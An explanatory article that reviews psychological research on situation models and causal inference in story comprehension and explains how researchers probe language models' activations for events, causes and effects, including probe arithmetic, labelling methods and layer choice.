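# Do language models build situation models of stories? Probing for events, causes and effects

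## What is a situation model, and how do readers use one to infer causes?

A situation model is a reader's mental representation of what a text describes: the people and things in it, where they are, when events happen, what the characters want and what causes what. It differs from a memory of the text's words. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998) recount in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* that, until the early 1980s, many psychologists thought understanding a text meant building a representation of the text itself and later retrieving it. Philip Johnson-Laird's *Mental Models* and Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch's *Strategies of Discourse Comprehension* brought the idea of situation models into cognitive psychology in 1983.

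Researchers now ask whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, form anything like a situation model when they process stories. Stories are a hard test because an event's cause often appears several clauses earlier, and the writer often leaves the connection unstated. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people handle this, and language model researchers borrow much of their vocabulary from that work.

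### Wording, textbase and situation

Van Dijk and Kintsch distinguished three levels at which a reader represents a text. An example is a two-sentence story that Murray Singer and colleagues used in their experiments: "Mark poured the bucket of water on the bonfire. The bonfire went out."

The surface code is a text's exact wording and syntax. A reader who remembers it knows that the second sentence was "the bonfire went out" and not "the fire died". According to the psychologists Graesser and Zwaan, people mostly remember the surface code of only the latest clause.

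The textbase represents the explicit content as a set of propositions, independent of their wording. Here, they are roughly POUR (Mark, water, on the bonfire) and GO OUT (bonfire). A paraphrase changes the surface code but not the textbase. Readers also add a few inferences at this level to connect the sentences, such as that both refer to the same bonfire.

The situation model represents the scene itself: a man by a fire empties a bucket over it, and the water puts the fire out. That last point is in neither sentence, so the reader supplies it from the knowledge that water extinguishes fire. AURA Lab's *Model of text comprehension* summarises experimental work showing that readers forget the wording fastest and the textbase more slowly.

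The classic demonstration that people store the situation is older than the term "situation model". In 1972 John Bransford and two colleagues had people listen to sentences about three turtles resting on a floating log while a fish swam beneath them. In a later recognition test, many listeners wrongly accepted a version in which the fish swam beneath "it", the log. Other listeners, who heard that the turtles rested *beside* the log, rarely made this mistake. The change of pronoun altered the wording and the textbase in the same way for both groups. But a fish under turtles that are on a log is also under the log, so the two versions describe the same situation, whereas they describe different situations if the turtles are beside the log. This design, in which a small change of wording alters the situation in one condition but not in the other, recurs throughout the work on language models.

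A situation model is also distinct from a schema, which is a reader's stored knowledge of a typical situation. Most adults have a schema for restaurant visits that includes a menu, a waiter and a bill. A situation model represents one particular visit, in which this customer ate that meal. Zwaan and Radvansky describe schemas as types and situation models as tokens, and readers use schemas to build situation models.

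### The five dimensions of the event-indexing model

In 1995, Zwaan, Langston and Graesser proposed the event-indexing model, in which readers break each event in a story down along five dimensions. Zwaan and Radvansky illustrate the process with a story about Peter, who takes an elevator to the fifth floor to find out what his professor thinks of a draft. He knocks, and the professor looks up from his work.

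| Dimension | What the reader keeps track of | In the story of Peter |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When events happen relative to each other | The knock comes before the professor looks up |
| Space | Where events happen | Peter goes from the elevator to the office door |
| Causation | Which events bring about others | The knock makes the professor look up |
| Intention | What characters want | Peter wants a verdict on his draft |
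| Protagonist | Who is involved, and what they are like | "He" is Peter, who is probably a student |

With each clause, the reader builds a small model of the event it describes and joins it to the model of the story so far. This should be easier when the new event has more in common with that larger model, such as the same time, the same place or a known goal. Reading times partly support this. Zwaan, Magliano and Graesser found that readers slow down at jumps in time and at causal breaks, and that the two delays add up when they coincide. In another study, people judged how closely pairs of verbs from a story belonged together, and their ratings rose almost linearly with the number of dimensions, out of five, that the two events shared. Each dimension contributed independently, even after the researchers controlled for how the words were related in the text and in the language.

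How quickly readers recognise a word can depend on how close the object it names is to the character in the situation described. In an experiment by Glenberg, Meyer and Lindem, a character called John either put on his sweatshirt before jogging or took it off. Two sentences later, readers took longer to recognise the word "sweatshirt" if John had left it behind, although the same number of words had gone by.

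The dimensions are not equally important, though. Readers can build detailed spatial layouts, but the evidence that they do so without being told to is weak. They seem to notice where a thing is mainly when its location might have consequences. In one set of stories, a pushpin either lay where the heroine might step on it or did not. Readers recognised the word "pushpin" faster in the dangerous version, even before anything had happened. Zwaan and Radvansky conclude that causes and motives form the backbone of a story's situation model. Their theory allows two events to share a causal index but, as they acknowledge, cannot record which event was the cause.

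### The causal network

In 1985, Tom Trabasso and Paul van den Broek described a story as a network of events with arrows running from causes to effects. They saw understanding the story as a kind of problem-solving in which the reader works out which events caused which. An event can have several causes, as when drought and a cigarette together start a brush fire, and a single cause, such as a tornado, can have many effects.

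An analyst uses a counterfactual test to decide where the arrows go. In *Causal Reasoning in the Comprehension of Simple Narrative Texts*, Fletcher and Bloom (1988) say that A causes B if, in the circumstances the text describes, B would not have occurred without A. The criterion comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who called it "necessity in the circumstances". It is deliberately broad and covers physical causes, motives, psychological reactions and events that merely make something possible.

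One of Fletcher and Bloom's stories illustrates the test. A farmer wants to get a stubborn donkey into his barn and thinks his dog's barking would frighten it in. The dog refuses to bark. The farmer asks his cat to scratch the dog, but the cat refuses too. So he drops a stone on the cat's tail, the angry cat scratches the dog, the dog barks and the donkey bolts into the barn. Fletcher and Bloom divide the text into 19 clause-length states. State 7 is the farmer's request to the cat, and state 10 is the cat's refusal. If the farmer had not asked, the cat could not have refused, so an arrow runs from state 7 to state 10, skipping the two clauses between them.

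The test depends on a human judge who can imagine the story without A, and it has a weakness well known to philosophers. If two people each empty a bucket big enough to put out the fire, it would still have gone out if only one of them had acted, so under the test neither person's action counts as a cause.

Trabasso and van den Broek reported that readers recall an event better when it has more causal links to the rest of the story, forward or backward, and when it lies on a chain of links running from the story's opening to its outcome. Readers also judge well-connected events to be more important. Fletcher and Bloom replicated the memory effects at the level of single propositions, with 48 students and eight ten-sentence stories. The number of causal links accounted on its own for 22% of the variance in recall, and a place on the main chain for 24%. The number of other propositions that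 mentioned the same person or thing accounted for only 2%. Together, the three measures accounted for 27%. The two causal measures overlap heavily, and shared reference adds nothing once they are included. Most of the variance in recall remains unexplained.

Other experiments found evidence that readers supply missing causal links. Singer and colleagues asked people "Does water extinguish fire?" after they read the bonfire story. People answered faster than they did after a version in which Mark only *placed* the bucket by the bonfire. The fire still goes out in that version, but the water cannot explain it, so readers apparently did not need the fact. Studies by Jerome Myers, Susan Duffy and others varied how strongly two sentences were causally related. People read the second sentence fastest when the relation was strong and slowest when there was none, but they recalled moderately related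 pairs best. Myers and colleagues reasoned that these pairs leave a gap that readers can and must fill, and that the effort makes the pair memorable. When Duffy and colleagues had people write a connecting sentence for every pair, the advantage of the moderate pairs disappeared, which fits that explanation well.

Readers can hold only a little of a text in short-term memory, which makes it hard to link distant events. Fletcher and Bloom compared three possible strategies for choosing what to keep there. An older rule, which favours topical and recent propositions, would let a reader detect 43% of the causal links in their stories. Keeping the latest event that has a cause but no consequence yet would raise this to 61%, and also keeping the character's current goal would raise it to 70%. Yet the second strategy best accounted for what the students recalled (31% of the variance, against 27%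 with goals and 21% for the older rule). Fletcher and Bloom found it somewhat surprising that including goals did not improve the account of recall. Later experiments that tested readers during the story did find that unfulfilled goals were highly available, so recall may be a poor way to test what readers keep in short-term memory.

Readers' memory of a finished story includes causal links between events that were far apart in the text. Van den Broek and Lorch (1993), in *Network Representations of Causal Relations in Memory for Narrative Texts*, showed people a statement from a story they had read and then timed how fast they recognised a second one. People recognised the second statement faster when the first was causally related to it, whether the two were adjacent in the story or far apart. If memory were a simple chain, with each event linked only to the next, the distant statements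 would not have shown this effect.

### How much do readers infer unprompted?

Memory experiments don't show when the reader made the inference, or whether an ordinary reader who expected no test would have made it. Psychologists argued over this through the 1990s.

McKoon and Ratcliff (1992) defended what they called the minimalist hypothesis, that readers automatically draw only inferences that rest on easily available information or are needed to make neighbouring statements cohere. Readers make other inferences strategically, when they have a purpose for doing so. Graesser, Singer and Trabasso argued for the opposing, constructionist view in *Constructing Inferences During Narrative Text Comprehension* (1994). They held that readers make an "effort after meaning", looking for coherence both between sentences and across the whole text, and keep asking why. Vanderbilt University's *Comments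 on Graesser, Singer, and Trabasso* (2019) includes the causes of an event and a character's higher goals among the inferences readers should make, because these explain the action. Readers should mostly not infer consequences or the minor steps of a plan, which don't explain it. For example, a reader told that Roger went to the grocery store infers that he wanted groceries, but not that he drove.

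Constructionists and minimalists can both accept the bonfire inference, since the sentences are adjacent and the inference relies on common knowledge. They disagree about cases like the stone on the cat's tail. The farmer's wish to make the cat angry is enough to explain that sentence, but a constructionist still expects the reader to connect the stone to the donkey. A minimalist expects this only if the reader can easily recall the donkey.

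The evidence was mixed. *Superordinate goal inferences*, by Long and Golding, found that people who did well on a comprehension test responded faster to words naming a character's higher goal than to words naming a minor step. They did so within 250 milliseconds, which leaves little time for deliberate strategy. People who did poorly showed no reliable difference. Albrecht and O'Brien's inconsistency experiments, in which a character acts against a trait described much earlier, also support the constructionist view.

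By contrast, McKoon (1991), in *Reading*, reported that readers do not always work out even whom a pronoun refers to. She and her colleagues showed people three-sentence texts about two characters, say Mary and John, at 250 milliseconds a word, and then tested a name just after "she". The name Mary had no advantage over John, even when the text was slowed down and readers were asked about the pronoun. An advantage appeared only when the text was also a single sentence, so that readers could anticipate both the pronoun and the question. At the fast rate, readers did connect "the criminal" with a burglar from an earlier sentence, so they had not been skimming. McKoon warned against generalising too far, since writers normally use a pronoun when one character already stands out. That warning does not undermine her broader point that a reader may work out one thing in a passage and leave another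 unresolved, so it makes little sense to ask whether she has "understood" it overall.

Defenders of minimalism objected that most experiments showing richer inference gave readers a reason to try harder. Singer and his colleagues replied in *Minimal or Global Inference during Reading* (1994). *Minimalism versus constructionism*, a commentary on the dispute, called the opposition a false dichotomy, on the grounds that even linking two neighbouring sentences often takes a model of the situation. That seems right for the bonfire example. The two sides disagreed less about links between distant sentences than their labels suggest, because both allowed that readers' aims affect what they infer. Singer and Halldorson found that people reading normally inferred why a character phoned the dentist, but people who were proofreading did not.

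Predictions are the least robust inferences readers make. When a businessman in a story fails to notice a banana peel, readers may briefly expect him to fall. Keefe and McDaniel detected this expectation immediately after the sentence but no longer detected it one sentence later.

### Good-enough reading

Readers can also misunderstand what a text states explicitly. Christianson and colleagues (2001) gave people sentences such as "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed". The grammar allows only one reading, in which Anna dresses herself and the baby spits up. But most people first take "the baby" as the object of "dressed", and many of them still believe after finishing the sentence that Anna dressed the baby, even though they also know that the baby spat up.

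In *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension*, Fernanda Ferreira and her colleagues concluded from such errors, and from similar ones with passive sentences, that people often stop at an interpretation that serves the task in hand, even if it is incomplete or inaccurate. Ferreira and Patson (2007), in *The 'Good Enough' Approach to Language Comprehension*, added that readers quickly interpret a few neighbouring words at a time, and that these interpretations can interfere with the meaning of the whole sentence.

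The cause of the errors is still in dispute. Slattery and colleagues (2013) found that readers build the correct structure for the Anna sentence but don't fully discard their first one. One self-paced reading experiment found that younger and older adults did not misinterpret sentences in non-standard word order when they had no special task, so the questions that experimenters ask afterwards may provoke some of the mistakes. Whatever the cause, researchers are comparing language models with people whose own situation models are partial and sometimes mistaken, so a program that fails to record some detail of a story may be doing no worse than a person.

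### How a language model processes a story

A language model is a program that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers use these probabilities to compute the surprisal of the word that actually comes next, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. After "the bonfire went", the word "out" should have low surprisal and "shopping" very high surprisal.

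Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of layers. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds something to it. Researchers call the vector that is updated from layer to layer the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer an activation, or hidden state. Attention is the part of a layer that carries information between tokens. It adds a mixture of information from other tokens to the current token's vector, weighted by relevance.

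Most chatbots use decoders, which process text from left to right. At each token, a decoder can attend to every earlier token that fits in its input, but never to later ones. Fletcher and Bloom's reader must choose a few propositions to hold on to, whereas a decoder at "out" can still attend directly to "poured", even if that word is several thousand tokens back. Because a decoder can't look ahead, it matters where researchers search its activations for causes and effects. The model computes its activations at "poured" without any information about what follows, so they can contain at most an expectation that the fire will die. It can represent the link between the two events as they occur in the story only from the second event onwards.

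## What would a language model need for us to say it has a situation model?

Here is a three-sentence story: "Nadia left the freezer door open. She fed the dog and went to work. When she came home there was water on the kitchen floor." Most readers conclude that ice in the freezer melted, although the text mentions neither ice nor melting. If we change "open" to "shut", the freezer no longer explains the water, and a reader can only guess at a cause, such as a burst pipe or the dog's bowl. The two texts form a minimal pair. They differ in one word but describe situations in which "Why was the floor wet?" has different answers.

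A chatbot that blames the freezer in the first version and not in the second has answered correctly, but we can't tell from its answers how it reached them. Saying that it has a situation model could mean any of four things, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Prediction for "open" | Prediction for "shut" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Facts about the described situation are decodable from the model's activations | The door is open and, by evening, the food has thawed | The door is shut and the food is frozen |
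| 2. The model updates these facts when the story changes them | The floor goes from dry to wet, and the food from frozen to thawed | Only the floor changes |
| 3. The activations represent causal links between events, including unstated ones | A link runs from the open door to the water | No link runs from the door to the water, and the cause is unknown |
| 4. The model's later predictions depend on these representations | After "She mopped up and went to shut the", "freezer" is likely, but less so if researchers edit the activations to say the door is shut | "Freezer" is unlikely, but more likely after the opposite edit |

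A fact is decodable if a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, can predict it for new texts more accurately than some stated baseline. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) formalize this idea in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* Let w be a situation, t(w) the text that describes it, a(t(w)) the activations the model computes from that text, and m(w) the fact of interest. The activations contain a model of the fact if some simple function g, usually a linear one, satisfies g(a(t(w))) ≈ m(w). They add that the result is trivial if an equally simple function could compute the fact directly from the text. The state of Nadia's freezer door is trivial because the text contains the word "open" or "shut". Whether the food has thawed is a better target, provided that the test stories also include freezers left open for only a second, so that the word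 "open" alone doesn't predict thawing.

Updating matters because a story can undo what it said earlier. If a neighbour closes the freezer at noon and a probe still reads "open" in the evening, the probe has probably picked up the earlier wording rather than the freezer's current state. Some updates concern things the new sentence doesn't mention. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) gives the example of a chest that contains only a key. After the sentence "You pick up the key", the chest is empty.

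A model could get all such facts right without representing that one event caused another. The door is open and the floor is wet in the original story, but also in one where the dog tips over its bowl beside an open freezer. To test whether a model represents a causal link, researchers therefore need stories in which the same two events occur with and without that link. It also helps if the stories leave the link unstated. *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding* (McClelland, Hill and colleagues, 2020) gives a pair of such stories, in which John puts beer in a cooler and goes to play volleyball. If someone takes the beer, he comes back to find it gone. If someone takes the ice, he finds the beer warm, however many sentences separate the two events.

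The fourth claim is needed because a probe can find information that the rest of the model doesn't use. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point to an earlier experiment on a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed the neuron's value at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. A stricter test would also look at mistakes. Harding proposed in 2023 that a representation must be capable of being wrong, and that its errors should explain the system's failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves this requirement out of its definition, but the requirement leads to a useful prediction that a model that wrongly encodes Nadia's freezer as shut should give a different cause for the water.

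But an intervention has to target information about the situation a story describes. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, switched off internal features that were more active in more story-like texts. In two models, this made choosing a story's ending harder than switching off random features did, and it didn't comparably impair answers to elementary science questions. So the models use something that matters for stories in particular, but it may not include details of the situation, such as which door a character left open.

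### Other ways to get the right answer

Suppose a model outputs "The floor was wet because Nadia left the freezer open." It could have produced this sentence in at least four ways without a situation model, and we can detect each one by changing the story in a different way.

**Word association.** Freezers, ice and water often appear together in text, so a model might name the freezer just because it is the word in the story most closely associated with "water". Association can explain a surprising amount. In 2006, Nieuwland and van Berkum gave people short Dutch stories, including one about a peanut that sings about a girl he has just met. They measured the N400, a brain response that is larger for less expected words. The N400 was smaller when the peanut "was in love" than when it "was salted", and researchers generally took this as evidence of a situation model in which the peanut had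 become a person.

Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2023), in *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?*, tested six Dutch language models on the 60 original story frames. Given only the last sentence, all six assigned higher probability to endings like "salted". Given the whole story, four lost this preference and two reversed it. The researchers then used a much simpler method. They averaged the word vectors of the preceding text (fixed lists of numbers that reflect which words each word tends to occur with) and measured how close the final word's vector was to that average. The preference also reversed with two of the three sets of vectors they tried. Averaging discards word order, and with it any record of who did what, so this reversal is weak evidence for situation models in people or language models.

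The remedy is to compare sentences that use the same words to describe different situations. "Nadia left the freezer door open and the pantry door shut" has the same words as "Nadia left the freezer door shut and the pantry door open". Averaging the word vectors therefore gives the same result for both sentences, although only the open freezer door explains the water.

**Narration order.** In the original story, the cause comes first and the effect last, so a model that always picks the first event as the cause will be right. It will be wrong if the story mentions the dog first, as in "Nadia fed the dog, left the freezer door open and went to work." The answer should stay the same if the story starts with the water and then goes back to the morning. It should change if the events happen in a different order, as when Nadia wakes to find water on the floor, gets bread out of the freezer and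 only then leaves the door open.

A subtler change keeps the order the same but alters the form of a verb. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) uses stories in which a character either "was washing" the dishes or has finished washing them. The difference affects whether the washing can explain a surprise at the end. In Nadia's story, the altered sentence would be "Nadia was closing the freezer door when the phone rang", which leaves it uncertain whether the door ever shut.

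**General world knowledge.** A model can learn that open freezers drip without registering anything about Nadia's freezer. Researchers can measure how much this knowledge contributes by asking the model, without giving it the story, what probably caused water on a kitchen floor. They can also add a fact to the story that cancels the usual connection, such as that the freezer has been empty and unplugged since spring. A model that still gives the freezer as the cause is relying on what it knows about freezers in general. But a situation model needs world knowledge too, since nobody could connect the open door to the water without it, so researchers need to rule out that the model used world knowledge alone.

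Water on the floor is more surprising if Nadia has shut the freezer than if she has left it open, so a probe meant to detect the causal link might detect only that the last sentence was easy to predict. To separate the two, researchers need one event that is expected but unrelated to the door, and another that the door made possible but nobody would expect. For the first, the freezer is shut, but the kitchen roof leaks and it rains all day, leaving water on the floor. For the second, the freezer is open, and Nadia comes home to find the dog asleep beside an empty ice-cream tub. A probe for causal links should connect the door to the tub but not to the rainwater.

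A model that fails one of these tests may still have a partial situation model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think many networks combine a model of the world with rules of thumb. Their example is a network trained on the board game Othello. The network represented the state of the board internally but relied on brittle shortcuts for its predictions.

### Can a model trained on text have one at all?

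McClelland and colleagues thought the language models of 2020 lacked something basic, a representation of the situation itself, which a silent film could convey as well as a text. Most models did only what the researchers called language-internal tasks, such as predicting a missing word, and the researchers argued that this limited them on tasks that depended on understanding a situation. The models also kept nothing from earlier situations once a text had left their input, somewhat like a patient with damage to the brain areas that form new memories. The researchers proposed training on pictures paired with descriptions, adding a separate memory and eventually letting systems act in a physical or simulated world.

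Developers have since built some of this, but researchers still dispute whether text alone is enough. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that nobody can settle that in advance, and that researchers should examine what a model has learned internally instead of relying on its scores, good or bad.

Li, Nye and Andreas did so, in reply to a similar argument that training on text cannot produce meaning. They used a concept from linguistics called an information state, the set of all situations compatible with the text so far. A statement is true if it holds in all of them, false if it holds in none and unknown otherwise. After Nadia's second sentence, "the freezer door is open" is true, "Nadia is at home" is false and "the dog is asleep" is unknown. They concluded that two models, BART and T5, had learned representations of this kind that were "structured, queryable and manipulable".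 In other words, the representations distinguished entities and their relations, a linear probe could read them, and editing them changed what the model wrote in predictable ways.

They claimed this only for simple settings and in a narrow sense of "meaning". Their statements also describe only the states of things and not what caused them, which matters for stories. A perfect information state of this kind would include an open freezer and a wet floor but no link between them.

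Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, warn against treating fluent text as evidence of thought. They distinguish formal competence, the mastery of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to use language in the world. In people, the two depend on different parts of the brain. Some people who have lost almost all language can still reason about cause and effect, and the brain's language network doesn't appear to track structure beyond the clause. Within functional competence, they distinguish world knowledge, such as knowing that ice melts, from situation tracking, such as knowing that Nadia's freezer is open.

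They found mixed evidence on situation tracking, and considered it still debatable whether a language model without added components could build robust situation models. Models seemed able to update what they represented, yet could produce contradictions such as "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." Their evidence from the brain is a good reason to test language and situation tracking separately. Because they accept that a system organised differently from the brain could behave in the same way, that evidence is a weaker reason to expect models to fail.

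### Summary, record or assembly on demand

A model could keep track of Nadia's kitchen in several ways, and a researcher who looks for only one may miss the others.

The model might store a summary of the situation at a single token position. A probe on the final full stop could then read the state of the door, the dog, Nadia and the floor, regardless of the question that followed. Older recurrent networks had to work roughly like this because they carried everything forward in one fixed-length vector.

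A transformer can instead store different facts at different token positions and use attention to retrieve them. It might store the door's state at "open" and Nadia's location at "work". *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes a mechanism like this, in which the model links a character, an object and the object's state at the token that names the state. When a question mentions the character and the object, the model looks back to retrieve the state.

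The model may instead put an answer together only when a question arrives. In that case, nothing in its activations connects the door to the water until someone asks why the floor was wet. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that the models they studied track objects in boxes this way, gathering the relevant facts only once the text makes clear which box is in question. The difference is easy to test in decoders because they can't look ahead, so nothing a probe finds in their activations for the story can be a response to a later question.

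A summary would count as a situation model, but we shouldn't require one, since human readers can't keep a whole story in short-term memory either. A distributed record should also count, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow the activations at all token positions in a layer to count together as one representation. But the record must contain more than the story's wording. Every decoder can attend to the earlier words, and a photocopy of the story preserves them too without having a situation model.

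On-demand assembly is harder to judge, because people also leave much of a story unresolved. In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) propose that the brain's language system yields only a shallow understanding. To build a situation model, it must pass information to other systems, and it may not do so when the reader is tired or uninterested. So a language model that hasn't worked out whether Nadia's dog is hungry by evening is doing no worse than most readers.

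The water is different because it needs an explanation. Constructionists would expect a reader to look for its cause at once, and so would minimalists if the open door is still easy to recall. If the link between the door and the water appears in a language model's activations only after a "why" question, the model can build that part of a situation model but did not build it while processing the story. The story can also prompt a model to use an earlier detail, without any question. To predict "freezer" after "She mopped up and went to shut the", a model has to use the open door. That is close to what minimalists say readers do, and it should count as a situation model for that part of the story.

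## How does a probe read a story's events from a model's activations?

To find out whether a model's activations record the state of Nadia's freezer, researchers collect many stories in which somebody leaves a door open or shut. They run the model on each story, save its activations and fit a probe that predicts "open" or "shut" from the activations alone. The model is frozen, meaning its weights don't change while the probe is fitted. As *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) points out, this keeps the activations from changing to suit the probe.

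### The steps

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the whole procedure to stories. It tests whether the activations at the end of one event predict what kind of event comes next, but the steps are the same for events the story has already told.

1. They collected stories by giving four language models the prompt "Write a long story" until each had written 500.
2. Another model, GPT-6 Sol, labelled the stories. It marked 23,355 main events and tagged each as a change within a character, between characters or in the world around them. An event could have several tags.
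3. As each frozen model wrote, they saved its activations from every layer at the ends of sentences.
4. They chose a token position (the end of each event) and a layer.
5. They fitted a separate probe for each tag on 300 of each model's stories, and used another 100 to choose the settings.
6. They tested the probes on the remaining 100 stories.
7. They compared the results with what a probe could achieve without the activations.

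They scored the probes by average precision, which is high when the events that have a tag get the highest scores. A probe that gives every event the same score has an average precision equal to the tag's frequency. For the next event, the four models' probes averaged between 0.64 and 0.75 across the tags, compared with 0.43 to 0.47 for this baseline.

For a second baseline, which used only the text, Jung and colleagues passed the story so far through a separate embedding model, which turns a text into one vector, and fitted the same kind of probe to that vector. Probes on the activations beat the better of two such text baselines by 0.04 to 0.09 for the next event, but had no reliable advantage for later ones. They did beat the frequency baseline for at least four events ahead. A researcher who had used only the frequency baseline might have concluded that the models' activations hold special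 information about distant events, when a general summary of the text predicts them about as well.

### The logistic probe

The most common probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the probe for "the freezer is open" has weights w = (2, 1) and b = −1. The activation for the "open" story is (1.2, −0.4), so the total is 2 × 1.2 + 1 × (−0.4) − 1 = 1.0, and σ(1.0) = 0.73. The activation for the "shut" story is (0.2, 0.1), so the total is −0.5, and σ(−0.5) = 0.38. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe classifies both stories correctly. On a graph of the two activation numbers, h₁ and h₂, the cut-off is the straight line 2h₁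 + h₂ = 1, and the stories lie on opposite sides of it.

A computer finds the weights by minimising a loss. With z for the total, and y = 1 for "open" and 0 for "shut", the loss over N stories is

L(w, b) = (1/N) Σ [log(1 + e^(zᵢ)) − yᵢzᵢ] + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The expression in square brackets is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. It is 0.31 for the "open" story and 0.47 for the "shut" story, so the average is 0.39. The last term, called regularisation, penalises large weights. Here ‖w‖² is 2² + 1² = 5, so the penalty is 2.5λ.

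Doubling w and b would make the probe more confident, with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.27. The average loss would fall to 0.22, but the penalty would rise to 10λ. If λ is 0.01, the total loss falls from 0.42 to 0.32, so the larger weights are better. If λ is 0.1, the total loss rises from 0.64 to 1.22, so the smaller weights are better.

The penalty matters because activations have so many dimensions. A linear probe on activations of 5,120 numbers can fit almost any labelling of 5,000 stories perfectly, even a random one, so its accuracy on the stories it was fitted to is not evidence that the activations encode the labels. Jung and colleagues tried five values of λ from 0.01 to 100 and kept the one that worked best on the validation stories. They also rescaled every dimension to the same spread, so that the penalty applied equally to all of them, and gave each story the same total weight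 however many events it contained.

Researchers can also use a simpler method that needs no fitting. They average the activations of all the "open" stories, do the same for the "shut" stories and subtract one average from the other. With the two stories above, this difference-of-means direction is (1.0, −0.5). Multiplying it by the two activations gives scores of 1.4 and 0.15, so a cut-off halfway between them separates the stories. The second weight is negative here but was positive in the logistic probe. Both probes work because many directions can separate so few examples.

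Difference of means is less prone to fitting accidents in the training data, but it ignores how the dimensions vary together. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) tested both methods on a model that was splitting biographies into separate claims, some of which contradicted the biography. The probes were scored by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Logistic probes fitted to the claims reached 0.96 to 1.00, depending on the comparison and the layer, and difference-of-means directions reached 0.86 to 1.00.

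### Where the labels come from

A probe can be only as good as its labels, and a causal link is harder to label than an open door.

Templates give the most certain labels because the researchers choose the facts before they write the text. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, picked random facts about two people and inserted them into sentences such as "Carol lives in Italy" and "Samuel works as cleaner". Real stories don't read like that, so they had GPT-3.5 rewrite each set of facts as a short story and then translate it into Spanish. They fitted their probes only to the templates but tested them on the stories and translations too. The stories are more realistic than the templates, but their labels are slightly less certain because rewriting can drop or blur a fact.

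Researchers can use a simulated world to label a text in which things change. Li and colleagues' study of BART and T5 used two such worlds, beakers of coloured liquid and a text adventure game, in which a program works out the state of everything after each step. Researchers could also label causal links by deleting one event, rerunning the simulation and checking whether a later event still happens, which in effect automates Fletcher and Bloom's counterfactual test. But this approach works only for the few kinds of things that the program simulates, and the resulting texts read more like instructions than stories.

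For ordinary prose, researchers need human annotators. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) had annotators label pairs of events from short passages. The first event directly causes the second if it is sufficient to produce it, and enables the second if it creates the conditions for it but isn't sufficient. Otherwise the two are unrelated. When a job applicant in one passage walks into an interview room and notices how large the panel is, the first event enables the second.

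These definitions don't match the counterfactual test, under which the first event is a cause only if it was necessary. If two people each empty a big enough bucket on the same fire, both directly cause it to go out by the annotators' definition, but neither does under the counterfactual test. Nadia's freezer is also hard to label. An annotator might call the open door a direct cause of the water, or might say that it only enabled the water because there also had to be ice inside.

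Annotators agree fairly well but far from perfectly about time order and causation. Johnson and colleagues reported an average κ of 0.68 for the two together. κ is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a κ of 0.68 means that they agree 84% of the time. Language models' labels matched the human labels less well, with a κ of about 0.56. The researchers later merged direct causes with enablement, so their final labels show only whether a link exists. The annotators also judged only neighbouring events in three-sentence passages, so these labels are a poor source of links between events many clauses apart.

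Jung and colleagues checked their machine-made labels on 30 stories. A majority of three human judges accepted 91.9% of the events GPT-6 Sol had picked out, but also 28.6% of the passages the researchers had chosen as difficult non-events. On the tags, agreement (κ) between the model and the human majority ranged from 0.63 to 0.85.

Specialists can instead write minimal pairs by hand. The dishwashing stories in *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* also include a second character arranging flowers in a vase, then several sentences of filler before a loud noise that either activity could explain. The linguists who designed the stories knew in advance how changing the verb form should affect the causal link. Such stories are realistic and their labels are fairly reliable, but they take so much work to write that there are rarely more than a few dozen.

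Researchers can produce more pairs if the wording states the relation. In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) used pairs such as "She breaks rules, so she was unable to join the team" and "She breaks rules, yet she was able to join the team". A language model generated 130 samples for fitting their probes, and the researchers checked 30 test samples themselves. But a probe could do well by recognising the word "so", which marks the causal link. For one probe, they used the answer the model was going to give as the label. This shows when the model settles on "able" or "unable", but not whether its activations record what the sentence describes.

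### Choosing a layer and a token position

A model with 60 layers has 60 activations for every token, and a probe could give a different result on each. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) found in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* that surface features of a text emerged in early layers and more abstract ones peaked in the middle. Other researchers have mostly chosen middle layers too. Feng and colleagues estimated how much each layer contributed to the model's answers and chose layer 20 of 40. Jung and colleagues used the layers that did best on their validation stories, which were layer 22 of 64 for one model and layer 36 of 60 for another.

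They were right not to choose the layer on the test stories, because the best of many layers can score well by luck. If a model's activations contained nothing about the freezer, each layer's probe should score about 50%, give or take 7 points, on 50 test stories, half labelled "open" and half "shut". But if the layers' errors were independent, the best of 64 would typically score about 66%.

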